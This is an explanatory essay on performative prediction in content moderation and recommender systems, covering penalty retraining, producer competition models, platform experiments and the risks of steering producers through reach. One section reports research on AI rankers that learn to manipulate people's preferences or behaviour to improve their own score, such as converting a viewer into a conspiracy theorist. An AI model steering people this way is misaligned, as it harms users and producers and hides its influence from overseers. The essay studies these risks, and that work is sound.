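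Differences in how producers respond change the best penalty only if the platform can treat producers differently. The response of 0.5 might be an average of s = 1 for half of producers and s = 0 for the other half. The best single penalty is 0.75 either way. With separate penalties, and the same collateral cost in each half, the platform would take 0.67 of the reach of those who respond and all the reach of those who don't, and the average loss would fall from 0.4375 to about 0.417. The heavier penalty would fall on the people whose behaviour it doesn't change, and would serve only to keep their posts from viewers. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews evidence that the effect of the same measure varies between people and over time, and uses this to support gradual and personalised moderation.

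### Producers who respond late

The original theory has no memory, since the posts depend only on the current classifier. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let them depend on the previous posts as well. In one of their cases, the population moves only part of the way to its new behaviour each round. Suppose that producers in the penalty example cover a fifth of the distance each month:

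new z = 0.8 × old z + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5t)

Monthly retraining now sets penalties of 1, 0.9, 0.83, 0.78 and so on. This kind of delay prevents overshooting, so the penalties fall gradually to the same stable point.

Delay does mislead a team that measures the response too soon. If the team removes all reach for one month, violations fall by 10%, though they would eventually have fallen by 50%. If it takes 10% as the full response, it will calculate a best penalty of 0.92 and end up with a long-run loss of 0.465. Plain retraining, without anticipating how producers respond, would have led to a lower loss of 0.444. Most of the experiments on producers described earlier ran for about two weeks. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) notes that the standard theory applies when a company deploys new models more slowly than society adapts to them. Platforms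 that update every few weeks may not meet that condition.

Memory can also amplify the response, for instance if producers copy whatever was common last month. In an example from Brown and colleagues, this stops retraining from converging once ε exceeds 0.5, although without memory it would converge for ε up to 1. Their general condition for convergence, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, is stricter than Perdomo and colleagues' for this reason. They acknowledge that nobody has a clear way to check in practice that a population responds by any fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive it is.

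They also model groups that learn about a new classifier at different speeds, just as a publisher with a social media editor may hear about a change before a hobbyist does. In a simulation with three groups of loan applicants, the best-informed group got about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed over the first ten rounds, after which the groups evened out. The platform can retrain every round or wait until all the groups have caught up. Waiting required fewer retrainings but took longer overall, and it did little to narrow the gap.

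### Mixing classifiers

Producers sometimes respond suddenly to a penalty. Suppose they violate a rule freely while the penalty removes less than half their reach, and stop completely once it removes half. A team that retrains its model will then alternate between removing all reach and removing none, as in an example from Perdomo and colleagues. When the penalty works, the data contain no violations, so the team concludes that the penalty is unnecessary.

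Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a platform can always find a stable arrangement if it may choose at random among several models. Many standard learning methods have an average loss that approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the platform uses any such method, a random mixture of the models it produces along the way is close to stable, however people respond and even if they remember past models. In the example, the platform could choose at random each week between a penalty of 0.5 and one just below it. Violations would average 0.5, and no single penalty would do noticeably better on those data.

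With the mixture, harm seen plus cost averages 0.375, because producers violate freely half of the time. If the platform kept the penalty at 0.5, the figure would be 0.125. The theorem removes the endless retraining, but it doesn't ensure that the platform keeps an effective deterrent.

Mixtures are useful partly because single stable models are hard to find. When people respond more strongly than the original theorem allows, computing a stable model is as hard as a class of problems called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient method. In strategic classification, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum probably can't be computed efficiently in general. These results concern worst cases, and a team with one penalty to set could try a few values.

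Trying values requires deploying models, which platforms can do only so often. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year. They call the assumption of weak and smooth responses "patently false in practice". Their method finds a stable mixture in about d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of adjustable settings and ε is the permitted error. They prove that when the permitted error is small, no method can do much better against the worst kind of population. A few dozen deployments a year would be plenty for a platform tuning one penalty, but too few to reach the worst-case guarantee for a classifier with millions of weights.

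*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) aims for low performative risk instead of stability, and its method needs no model of how people respond. The platform knows its own loss, so it deploys slightly different models and observes how the population changes with each. At the stable penalty of 0.667, a team could try 0.65 and 0.68. Once producers had adjusted, harm seen plus cost would be 0.4475 and 0.4424 respectively, so the team would move toward the heavier penalty and eventually reach 0.75. The team could easily miss this difference of about 1% if producers were slow to respond or an election intervened. If managers measured success as harm suppressed minus cost, the trials would give 0.2275 and 0.2176, and the team would lighten the penalty.

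## What producers make when they compete for rank

A producer's reach in a feed depends on what other producers post as well as on what the platform does, so a ranking change that leads one producer to improve can lead a rival to give up. Economists and computer scientists model this as a game in which each producer chooses what to make, knowing that the others are choosing too. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no producer can gain by changing only their own.

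### Making something for everybody

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, call their version an exposure game. The ranking software describes each viewer by a list of numbers, c, which records how much the viewer likes various kinds of content. It describes each post by a similar list, s. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives a match score, c·s. Each of n producers chooses one s, and producer i's share of a viewer's attention is

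exp(c·sᵢ/τ) / (exp(c·s₁/τ) + … + exp(c·sₙ/τ))

Producers want the highest share of attention, averaged over all viewers. The temperature τ controls how strictly the ranking follows the scores. When τ is near zero, the best match gets all the attention. At higher values, weaker matches get some too, as they do when a platform explores by showing people posts it is unsure about to learn how they react.

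Suppose half the viewers like only sport, the other half like only politics, and there are four producers. A pure sport channel scores 1 with sport fans and 0 with the rest, while an even mixture scores 0.71 with both. If all four make the mixture, each gets 25% of the attention. At τ = 0.1, a producer who switches to pure sport gets 43%, so the four don't all stay with the mixture. Once two producers cover sport and two cover politics, a producer who goes back to the mixture gets about 4%. At τ = 1, a producer who switches to pure sport gets only 22.5%, so all four stay with the mixture.

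Hron and colleagues prove the general version. When τ is high enough, everyone making content for the average viewer is at least approximately an equilibrium. When τ is low, producers look for a niche and try to keep it. In some cases there is no equilibrium in which each producer settles on a single kind of post, so they may keep changing what they make. Exploration can hurt niche producers even though it shows their work to more people, because some of those people don't want it and the niche's own audience is shown something else.

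The result depends on how well a mixed channel scores with each group. The model fixes the sum of the squares of each post's numbers at 1, so a half-and-half channel scores 0.71 with each group instead of 0.5. If it scored 0.5, a producer who switched to sport would get 26% even at τ = 1, and the mixture would no longer be stable. A real channel that splits its time between football and elections may well score closer to 0.5.

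Exploration also weakens demotion. If a platform takes 0.2 off the score of one of two equally good posts, that post's share falls from 50% to 12% at τ = 0.1, but only to 45% at τ = 1. So the same penalty can give producers a strong reason to change on one platform and little reason on another.

### When producers specialise

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models producers who choose both the genre and the quality of their posts. Better posts cost more to make, whereas in the exposure game every post costs the same. Each post is a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. The cost is the quality raised to a power b, which is at least 1. Each viewer gets the post with the highest match score, and a producer's profit is the number of viewers won minus the cost.

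No producer in this game can settle on one post, because a rival could make something slightly better and take the audience. In equilibrium, producers therefore vary their work unpredictably. The important question is whether they vary only its quality, and so all make one genre, or vary the genre too.

Take two equal groups of viewers with nothing in common. Giving both groups a post they value at 10 takes a list of numbers √2 times as long as giving it to one group, so it costs 2^(b/2) times as much. It also wins twice as many viewers. Serving both is worthwhile if 2^(b/2) is at most 2, which means that b is at most 2. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt prove that this is the exact limit, and that for two equal groups whose tastes lie at an angle θ the limit is

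b* = 2/(1 − cos θ)

When b is at or below b*, there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same genre. Above b*, producers must specialise. For two groups whose tastes are 90 degrees apart, b* is 2; at 60 degrees it is 4, and at 30 degrees it is about 15. It does not depend on the number of producers. As in the exposure game, a lot depends on the cost of pleasing two audiences with one post. If the costs of pleasing each group were added together before being raised to the power b, b* for groups with nothing in common would be 1 rather than 2.

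When all producers make one genre, competition eliminates their profit, so their total spending on their work equals what the audience is worth to them. If a platform halves the genre's audience, that spending also halves, and quality falls by 29% when b = 2. Specialised producers can keep a profit because each has fewer close rivals, so they may have some room to absorb a cut in audience.

Demoting a whole subject can reduce the work producers put into each post, which a count of posts would miss. American news outlets kept posting to Facebook after it demoted news, but nobody checked how much work went into the posts. The outlets also had audiences elsewhere, which would weaken the demotion's effect on their effort.

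### Clickbait that comes with quality

Producers in both models can only win viewers by making something those viewers like. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) add tricks. Each producer chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of gaming, g, such as a sensational headline. In their simplest case:

engagement = q + g

cost to the producer = q + γg

value to the viewer = q − g/t + α

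Because γ is less than 1, gaming is the easier way to raise engagement. The viewer's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the value the viewer gets from a post made with no effort. The viewer rejects any post whose value to them is below zero, and the platform shows the most engaging of the rest. Being shown is worth 1 to the producer.

Let t be 1 and α be 0, so that viewers reject any post with more gaming than quality. Because gaming takes little effort, every producer uses as much as viewers will tolerate, so g equals q. A producer who wants a more sensational headline must first put more work into the article, or readers will leave. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when all viewers have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort, a post with more gaming has at least as much quality as one with less.

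They looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed in a sample from their feeds. Angrier tweets had more likes, though the correlations were weak (0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). They used anger as a measure of gaming and likes as a measure of quality. But people may simply like angry tweets, which would produce the same correlation without any extra effort from the people writing them.

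The model's most surprising result is that making gaming harder can lower quality. With two producers, each spends a random amount between 0 and 1, and the winning post costs two thirds on average. If γ, the cost of a unit of gaming, is 0.5, a post with quality q costs 1.5q, so the winning post has an average quality of 0.44. If the platform hides its formula, producers have to work harder to find out which tricks succeed. Suppose this raises γ to 0.9. Producers still use as much gaming as viewers will accept, but it takes up more of their budget, and the winning post's average quality falls to 0.35. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula could improve what people see.

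Demotion reduces how much gaming adds to a producer's score, rather than making gaming harder. Suppose the platform gives a unit of gaming a credit of w in the score, while a unit of quality still gets 1. As long as w is above γ, gaming is still the easier way to climb the ranking, so producers do exactly what they did before. Once w falls below γ, they all stop gaming.

| Ranking | Quality of the post shown | Gaming in it | Value to the viewer |
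|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming costs nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5, demotion removes 40% of the credit for gaming | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5, demotion removes 60% of the credit | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last two rows extend the model of Immorlica and colleagues, who compare engagement ranking only with ranking purely on quality and with random selection. These rows suggest that a platform could try a mild demotion, see no change and wrongly conclude that producers don't respond. On a real platform the change would be less abrupt, because gaming is easier for some producers than for others and they would give it up at different levels of demotion. The platform must also be able to tell gaming from quality, or producers will disguise gaming as quality.

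Ranking by engagement can be worse for viewers than picking posts at random. Suppose α is 1 and tricks take no effort to add. Under engagement ranking, producers add tricks until viewers get no benefit from the post. Under random selection, neither effort nor tricks improve a post's chances, so producers use neither and viewers get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random selection is better for viewers whenever they are alike and α is positive. If viewers differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for them.

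When viewers differ in tolerance, ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case where this happens. Each producer can win only the viewers at one level of tolerance, so producers have little to gain and put in little effort.

### Accurate matching and the number of posts

Many producers already know what they make and decide only how much of it to post. This is the choice studied in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Each producer i makes xᵢ posts, and the ranking favours each of them by an amount mᵢ, which rises with how well the producer suits the viewer. Producer i's share of the viewer's attention is

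mᵢxᵢ / (m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ)

The producer wants a large share, but every post takes effort. A more accurate ranking increases the gap in m between good and poor matches.

Suppose two producers compete for one kind of viewer, and making a post costs as much as 0.5% of that viewer's attention is worth.

| How strongly the ranking favours the better match | Attention going to the better match | Posts by both producers |
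|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 100 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 75 |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 36 |

A producer with a 9 to 1 advantage gets most of the attention without posting much, and the other producer can't catch up by posting more. Yao and colleagues prove that, for one kind of viewer, satisfaction always rises as matching gets more accurate, but the total number of posts falls once accuracy passes a certain level. They call satisfaction the short-term goal and the number of posts the long-term one, because viewers eventually need something new to watch.

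The same formula applies to a demotion, which lowers one producer's m. If the platform halves m for one of two equally matched producers, each cuts output by 11%, from 50 posts to 44. The demoted producer earns less from each post, and the other faces less competition. Viewers see less of the demoted producer's work, but it still makes up half of all posts.

With a third equal producer, each makes 44 posts before the demotion. If one producer's m is then halved, even their first post would earn no more than it costs, so they stop posting and the other two increase to 50 each. How far a demotion drives someone out may therefore depend less on its size than on how many others make the same thing. The demoted producer stops completely because every post in this example costs the same. A producer whose first few posts cost almost nothing would cut back instead.

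Yao and colleagues ran two sets of simulations with 1,000 viewers and 200 producers, one with made-up tastes and the other with tastes estimated from film ratings. Total output fell as matching became more accurate, even though viewers differed and each extra post took more effort to make than the last. Tuning the amount of exploration raised a combined measure of satisfaction and volume by over 20%, though that figure depends on the weight the researchers gave to volume relative to satisfaction.

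If more exploration leads to more posts, as in this model, but also blander ones, as in the exposure game, a platform would have to decide which effect matters more. Neither model can be used to weigh the two effects against each other, because the exposure game fixes how much producers make and this model fixes what they make.

### A minimum quality for exposure

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that is funded by advertising and rewards producers' effort with reach. Quality is a producer's ability multiplied by their effort, and their payoff is the value of the attention they receive minus that effort.

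Suppose the platform shows viewers everything in their favourite category regardless of quality. Producers get the same reach however little effort they make, so they make none, and viewers stop watching. Real rankings give quality some weight, but the case shows that relevance alone doesn't reward it. Chen and colleagues then add a minimum quality for exposure, which partly restores effort. Able producers do just enough to reach the minimum, and less able ones drop out.

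Say Ines and Paul both make cooking videos, and each would work up to ten hours to reach every cooking fan. Ines produces 3 points of quality an hour and Paul produces 1.

| Minimum quality | Ines | Paul | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 |
| 6 | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 |
| 9 | 3 hours | 9 hours | 18 |
| 12 | 4 hours | Quits | 12 |
| 27 | 9 hours | Quits | 27 |

Raising the minimum from 9 to 12 makes Ines's videos better but lowers the total, because Paul stops posting when he would need twelve hours to earn something worth ten. A platform that looked only at the videos still in the feed would see average quality rise from 9 to 12.

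A second, higher threshold can lead Ines to make better videos without making Paul quit. The platform keeps the minimum at 9 for cooking fans and also shows any video of quality 21 or more to people who don't care about cooking. Suppose this extra reach is worth five more hours to either producer. Ines now does best by working seven hours, which leaves her eight hours ahead instead of seven. Paul stays at 9, and total quality is 30. Cooking fans get better videos because the platform shows some of them to people they don't interest. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy and show that the most profitable ranking uses it even when the platform knows everyone's abilities.

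The most profitable ranking also has an "attention cliff": producers below a certain ability get no exposure, and those just above it get a substantial amount. A little exposure would motivate only a little effort, and the resulting post would not be worth anybody's time. This is an argument against partial demotion. If the platform halved the reach of both cooking channels but kept the minimum at 9, and half the reach were worth five hours of work, Paul would quit and Ines would keep working three hours. In the theory of retraining, gradual penalties were better because they keep a classifier stable, so the two considerations conflict.

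A sharp quality cutoff leads producers of very different ability to make work of about the same quality, with the abler ones making less effort than they could. Chen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an advertising-funded platform sets the cutoff higher than is best for viewers when it can't observe how much viewers value quality or how able producers are. Small categories suffer most, and some may disappear.

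All of this assumes that the platform can measure quality, perhaps by showing each post to a few randomly chosen viewers. If it measures engagement instead, producers can use tricks to meet the minimum. In the clickbait example, a post that needs an engagement of 0.8 would have a quality of only 0.4, and tricks would make up the rest.

### What platforms have tested

Most of these predictions have never faced real producers.

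| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| More exploration leads to broader, more similar content | Proof, and simulations based on film and music ratings |
| Producers specialise when pleasing two audiences is expensive | Proof, and calculations from film ratings |
| Gaming and quality rise together | Proof, and a weak correlation on Twitter |
| Making gaming costlier lowers quality | Proof |
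| More accurate matching reduces the number of posts | Proof and simulations |
| A minimum quality for exposure restores effort | Proof |

The field experiments on exposure support one assumption behind the models, that producers make more when they get more attention, though the responses were small. Yao and colleagues report that Instagram has found a significant correlation between how many views producers get and how much content they make, but a confidentiality agreement covers the details.

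*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a live experiment on an intervention designed for competing producers. It starts from the idea that producers crowd around popular tastes because they change their work in small steps. In its example, five producers face five groups of viewers, one in the middle and four around it. Everyone would be well served if each producer took one group, but two producers stay in the middle and a third stays between two outer groups, serving neither well, because a small step towards either one loses more viewers than it gains. When the platform halves the reward for serving the middle group, the producers spread out and cover all five.

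The paper proposes three ways to direct producers towards neglected viewers. The platform can pay producers more for serving these viewers, make the viewers' feeds more random, or consider more posts when choosing what to show them. In simulations, all three raised viewers' overall satisfaction. The live experiment tested only the last.

The experiment ran for three weeks on a large short-video platform. Each arm paired 3% of producers with 3% of users, and those users saw only those producers' videos. This avoids the usual problem of a producer having viewers in both arms. Normally, the platform considers a new video for a viewer only if it is among the 1% most relevant to that person. In the test arm, the platform relaxed this limit for groups whose like rate had been slipping, in the extreme case to the top 90%, and updated the limits every day.

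Likes per view rose by 1.13%, views of new videos by 0.76%, and the number of topics the average user watched by 0.71%, all statistically significant. Yao and colleagues take the gains as a sign that many producers had begun to make more videos for niche audiences. But the ranking had also changed, and showing neglected viewers a wider choice of the same videos could have produced all three gains. The published results don't include what the producers in each arm made.

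The number of producers active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. For the larger producers, the changes over the three weeks were −0.2%, +0.24% and +0.48%. Yao and colleagues see a promising trend and suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most producers to respond. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, and changes this small could also be noise.

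## How steering a population through reach could go wrong

The short-video platform in Yao and colleagues' live experiment widened its rankings partly so that producers would make more for neglected viewers. This was steering, because the platform chose a ranking rule for how it would change the people it ranks. Few viewers would object to that aim, but a platform can also steer producers toward a bad aim, or toward a good one that it measures badly. How much damage this could do depends first on how far the platform can move its producers.

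### How far a platform can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this. An investigator chooses a group of participants, who may be producers or viewers, and a set F of changes that the platform could make to its algorithm. The investigator also chooses a measure of distance, such as the difference between two video lengths. If z(u) is participant u's data today and z_f(u) is what it would become after change f, the platform's performative power is

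P = the largest value, over every change f in F, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Suppose 100 people make videos and the investigator cares about length. A ranking rule that favours long videos would lead 30 of them to add four minutes each, an average change of 1.2 minutes across the group. A rule that favours short videos would lead 50 of them to cut two minutes each, an average change of one minute. If the platform has only these two options, P is 1.2 minutes.

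An experiment that tests one change, such as Twitter's boost, which raised posting by 1.7%, gives only a minimum for P, because another change might move people further. The average change in output can also understate how far producers move on average. If a new rule leads half of all producers to post 10% more and the other half to post 10% less, the average change is zero, but the average producer has moved by 10%. The small responses in the boost experiments therefore don't prove that platforms have little power over producers.

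A platform with performative power can lower its model's average error without improving the model. Hardt and colleagues mention a platform that rewards consistent videos because their audiences are easier to predict. Suppose a model's average error in predicting views is 1 for 50 consistent producers and 4 for 50 erratic ones, or 2.5 overall. Engineers could lower the overall error by improving the predictions for erratic producers. The platform could instead demote those producers. If half of them then became consistent, the overall error would fall to 1.75, and if half quit, it would fall to 2. In both cases, the model's error for each kind of video would stay the same.

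Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can lower a platform's loss by at most 4LP compared with fitting the model to existing data, where P is the platform's performative power and L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. A platform with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a platform to a price taker, a firm too small to affect the market price. But the limit can be much larger than the actual reduction in loss. In the earlier example of choosing a penalty, 4LP is about 1.33, while steering lowers the loss by less than 0.01.

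A platform's power over a producer depends heavily on what she could get elsewhere. If exposure on one platform is worth ten hours of work to her, and another platform offers her something worth seven, no ranking rule can get more than three hours out of her. Personalised rules increase a platform's power because it can ask each producer for the most that person would do. Hardt and colleagues show that competition can leave two platforms with no power when they offer identical services and each producer joins whichever asks for less. Few real producers can switch that easily, since their followers usually stay behind.

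### The argument for worrying

The worrying case is an AI ranker that steers producers without being asked to. The ranker would have to learn how producers respond to reach, and changes in their behaviour would have to improve its score on its objective within the period it optimises over. People would have to miss the changes or fail to connect them to the ranking, and producers would have to be unable or unwilling to leave.

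Rankers have limited ability to predict how producers will respond. Facebook has built predictions of who will post more into its feed, but these cover how much people post, not what they make. Dean and colleagues note that most simulators for training recommenders ignore producers' decisions and treat the supply of content as fixed.

However, a system can end up steering without predicting the effects of its actions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of this, in which a program must predict two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. If the program forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. Forecasting too high slightly reduces accuracy now but improves it by more later.

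Ordinary training did not produce this trick, because it adjusted the program only for its current errors. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection rewards whatever has worked over time, and it often favoured programs that made the numbers easier to predict. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection made viewers' interests change earlier, faster and further. The company's stated goal, accurate prediction, was the same with and without the selection.

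Platforms do something similar when a team tries several models and keeps the one with the best results. Their tests probably hide most of the gains from steering producers. In a viewer-side experiment, when a producer changes their work in response to the new ranking, both groups of viewers see the change, so the comparison captures little of the gain. An experiment that pairs separate producers with separate viewers, as Yao and colleagues' did, would reveal it. A company that adopts better experiments to understand its producers may therefore also end up selecting models that steer them.

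The ranker's time horizon matters because producers change slowly. Suppose that demoting a genre lowers a platform's engagement by two units a month for three months, while viewers miss what they liked, and that producers then switch to something that raises engagement one unit a month above its original level. The platform recovers the lost engagement nine months after the demotion began. A ranker that optimises for this week's engagement would not learn this strategy, while one that optimises over two years might.

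In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a viewer called Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100 the first time. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. More generally, they prove for a simple class of cases that a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change someone's tastes if doing so raises the long-run average score.

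Optimizing over a short horizon isn't safe either. Clickbait increases engagement at first but later erodes viewers' trust in the platform, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

The long horizon may be the least realistic part of the argument at present. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the consequences of a series of actions, is the obvious way to build a ranker that plans ahead. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes its use in recommenders as promising but largely experimental. A team could still introduce a long horizon by choosing models for their results over several quarters, even if each model only predicts the next click.

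The change could easily go unnoticed, because a platform can't tell from its totals whether producers adapted or selection changed the mix of producers, and a producer can't tell a demotion from a slow week. A company that makes most of its sales through one website can't leave the way a hobbyist can.

### From viewers to producers

Most research on systems that learn to influence people is about viewers, so applying it to producers is an inference. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated viewers whose tastes change with what they see. A recommender that used reinforcement learning pushed their tastes toward one spot, and a short-sighted one did so less. Both moved viewers away from where their tastes would have drifted with random recommendations. But the researchers wrote the rules by which the viewers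 changed, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

The inference is partly reasonable. Changing one producer alters what thousands of viewers see, so the platform has more to gain from it than from changing one viewer. Producers also watch their numbers and often need the money. But they know the platform is judging them, can compare experiences with each other, and may have professional standards that a casual viewer doesn't need.

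It can also be hard to decide whether steering has harmed a producer. Say a woman who makes documentaries loses her reach, switches to reaction videos, and a year later says she prefers them. The platform has led her away from work she valued, which is a harm by her original wishes but a benefit by her present ones.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious rules allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing. For Bob, the only policy this rule allows is doing nothing.

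### The wrong target, and errors that fall unevenly

Steering can go wrong without any bad intention if the ranking score measures the wrong thing. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, quotes a simplified formula that Thorburn, Bengani and Stray wrote to show how a social media feed might score posts:

value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

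The last three terms are demotions. Suppose a teasing headline raises the chance of a share from 0.05 to 0.15 and the classifier's estimate that the post is clickbait from 0.10 to 0.15. The higher chance of a share adds 1 to the score and the higher clickbait estimate subtracts 0.5, so a producer gains by writing clickbait even though the feed demotes it.

Brown's broader objection is that clicks and viewing time are weak evidence of what people want on reflection. Somebody who is trying to quit gambling may still stop at every video about it. A ranker that fits his behaviour shows him more gambling videos. If it also steers, producers make more of them and fewer of the videos he wishes he watched. The better the ranker anticipates producers, the worse the outcome is for him, as it was for viewers when a team tried to maximise the harm it suppressed.

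Errors can also push some groups of producers out. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that models trained on past interactions can underestimate the appeal of work by producers who have had little exposure. Suppose two groups make videos that 6% of viewers would click, and the platform shows only videos with a predicted rate above 5%. If the model predicts 4% for the second group, nobody sees their videos, so the platform collects no clicks that could correct the estimate. Some of those producers will quit, and others will copy the first group. After that, the data contain hardly any evidence that the model was wrong.

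Penalties on whole accounts can magnify an uneven error rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of one group's harmless posts and 10% of another's, perhaps because the second group writes in a dialect it handles badly. The platform demotes everything from an account with two or more flagged posts in three months, and each producer makes 20 harmless posts in that period. If the errors are independent, about 6% of the first group lose reach for all their posts, compared with 61% of the second. The second group is therefore about ten times as likely to lose reach, although the classifier's error rate is only five times as high for them.

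Better classifiers would reduce this problem but would not guarantee fair exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that viewers pay most attention to the top of a list, so a tiny difference in score can make a large difference in reach. Early engagement brings more exposure, which brings more engagement. This favors established producers and gives people a reason to buy fake clicks.

### When producers become more alike

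A ranker can make producers more alike while viewers report that they are satisfied. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that shows each viewer the producers whose opinions are closest to the viewer's own. Producers get feedback only from the viewers they reach, and their opinions drift toward those of these viewers. If two producers start at 0.3 and 0.5 on an opinion scale, and each producer's viewers average 0.4, both producers will drift toward 0.4. Viewers' opinions also drift toward those of the producers.

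Schüepp and colleagues prove that a recommender that simply maximises satisfaction leads producers to cluster, and they find the same in simulations. An alternative that accounts for the viewer's wider social circle produces fewer clusters but less satisfaction, so a company that checks only its satisfaction scores would reject it.

The model covers opinions, not quality or format, and it assumes that producers adapt to whoever sees them. In the exposure game of Hron and colleagues, by contrast, a ranking that strictly follows its scores encourages producers to find different niches. The results differ partly because producers in the exposure game compete for attention, while those in this model absorb their audience's views. A platform can't work out from theory alone whether its ranking will make producers more similar, but it can measure how varied their work is before and after a change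 to the ranking.

### Political use that looks neutral

So far the harm has been accidental, but a platform could also steer opinion on purpose. Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, simulated this on two real Twitter networks, one of people discussing the 2016 American election and the other France's Yellow Vest protests. They took 30,000 users from each and gave every user an opinion between 0 and 1, based on their tweets. In the simulation, a user who sees a post within 0.1 of their own opinion moves 0.3% of the way toward it.

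The simulated platform can secretly hide some of a user's posts from a particular follower. Each day it chooses the cuts that best serve its aim, but on average it may cut at most 5% of the flow of posts across the network's links. Chen and Zaman compared the results after a year with the same simulation without hiding.

| Aim | US election network | Yellow Vest network |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average opinion | 9% higher | 12% higher |
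| Bring opinions together | Variance 7% lower | Variance 23% lower |
| Push opinions apart | Variance 40% higher | Variance 60% higher |

An audit that counted the shadow banned accounts on each side would miss the bias. In the election network, the platform aimed to move opinion toward Trump but shadow banned Republicans at a slightly higher rate than Democrats. In the other network, it aimed to help the Yellow Vests but shadow banned their supporters at nearly three times the rate of their opponents.

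Suppose 11 people in a line hold opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each follows their immediate neighbours. To raise the average, the platform hides everyone's posts from the neighbour just above them, so that people hear only from those with higher opinions. This shadow bans ten of the 11 people, on both sides of the question. The bias shows only in the direction of the hidden links, which all run from a lower opinion to a higher one. Chen and Zaman therefore recommend auditing links instead of users.

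The simulation shows that such a policy could be hard to detect, but it is weak evidence that the policy would work on people. Chen and Zaman chose the strength of persuasion themselves, and in their model nobody posts less, moves elsewhere or becomes suspicious. Users' posts change because they have read different things, not because they have lost reach. The method also can't push anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already in the network, because it hides posts but doesn't add any.

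### Amazon and the seller who charges less elsewhere

A platform that sells things itself may also use its rankings for its own commercial benefit. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states accuse Amazon of punishing sellers who offer their goods more cheaply on other sites. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026), the penalties alleged in that state's separate case include losing the "Buy Box" (the part of a product page with the purchase buttons), having listings made less prominent, and having them suspended. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the FTC's complaint uses the word "steers", although it applies the word to shoppers.

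Suppose a company sells 900 lamps a month on Amazon at $25, with a profit of $5 each, and 100 on its own website at $22, with a profit of $7 each because it pays no fees. If Amazon's penalty for the lower price elsewhere halves the company's Amazon sales, it loses $2,250 a month. Raising the price on its own site to $25 would cost it at most $700 a month, even if it lost every customer there. So it raises the price, and shoppers who never use Amazon pay more. If the company sold only 100 lamps on Amazon and 900 on its own site, the penalty would cost $250 a month and it could reasonably ignore it.

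If the allegation is true, this is the clearest case of producers changing what they do because of reach. The rule is easy to understand, complying takes a minute, and many sellers can't afford to leave. According to The Sling, a site that covers competition policy, Amazon disputes this interpretation and argues that the practice only ensures low prices on Amazon, which helps shoppers. A store has a legitimate reason not to promote overpriced goods, but a seller can satisfy Amazon either by lowering the price there or by raising it everywhere else.

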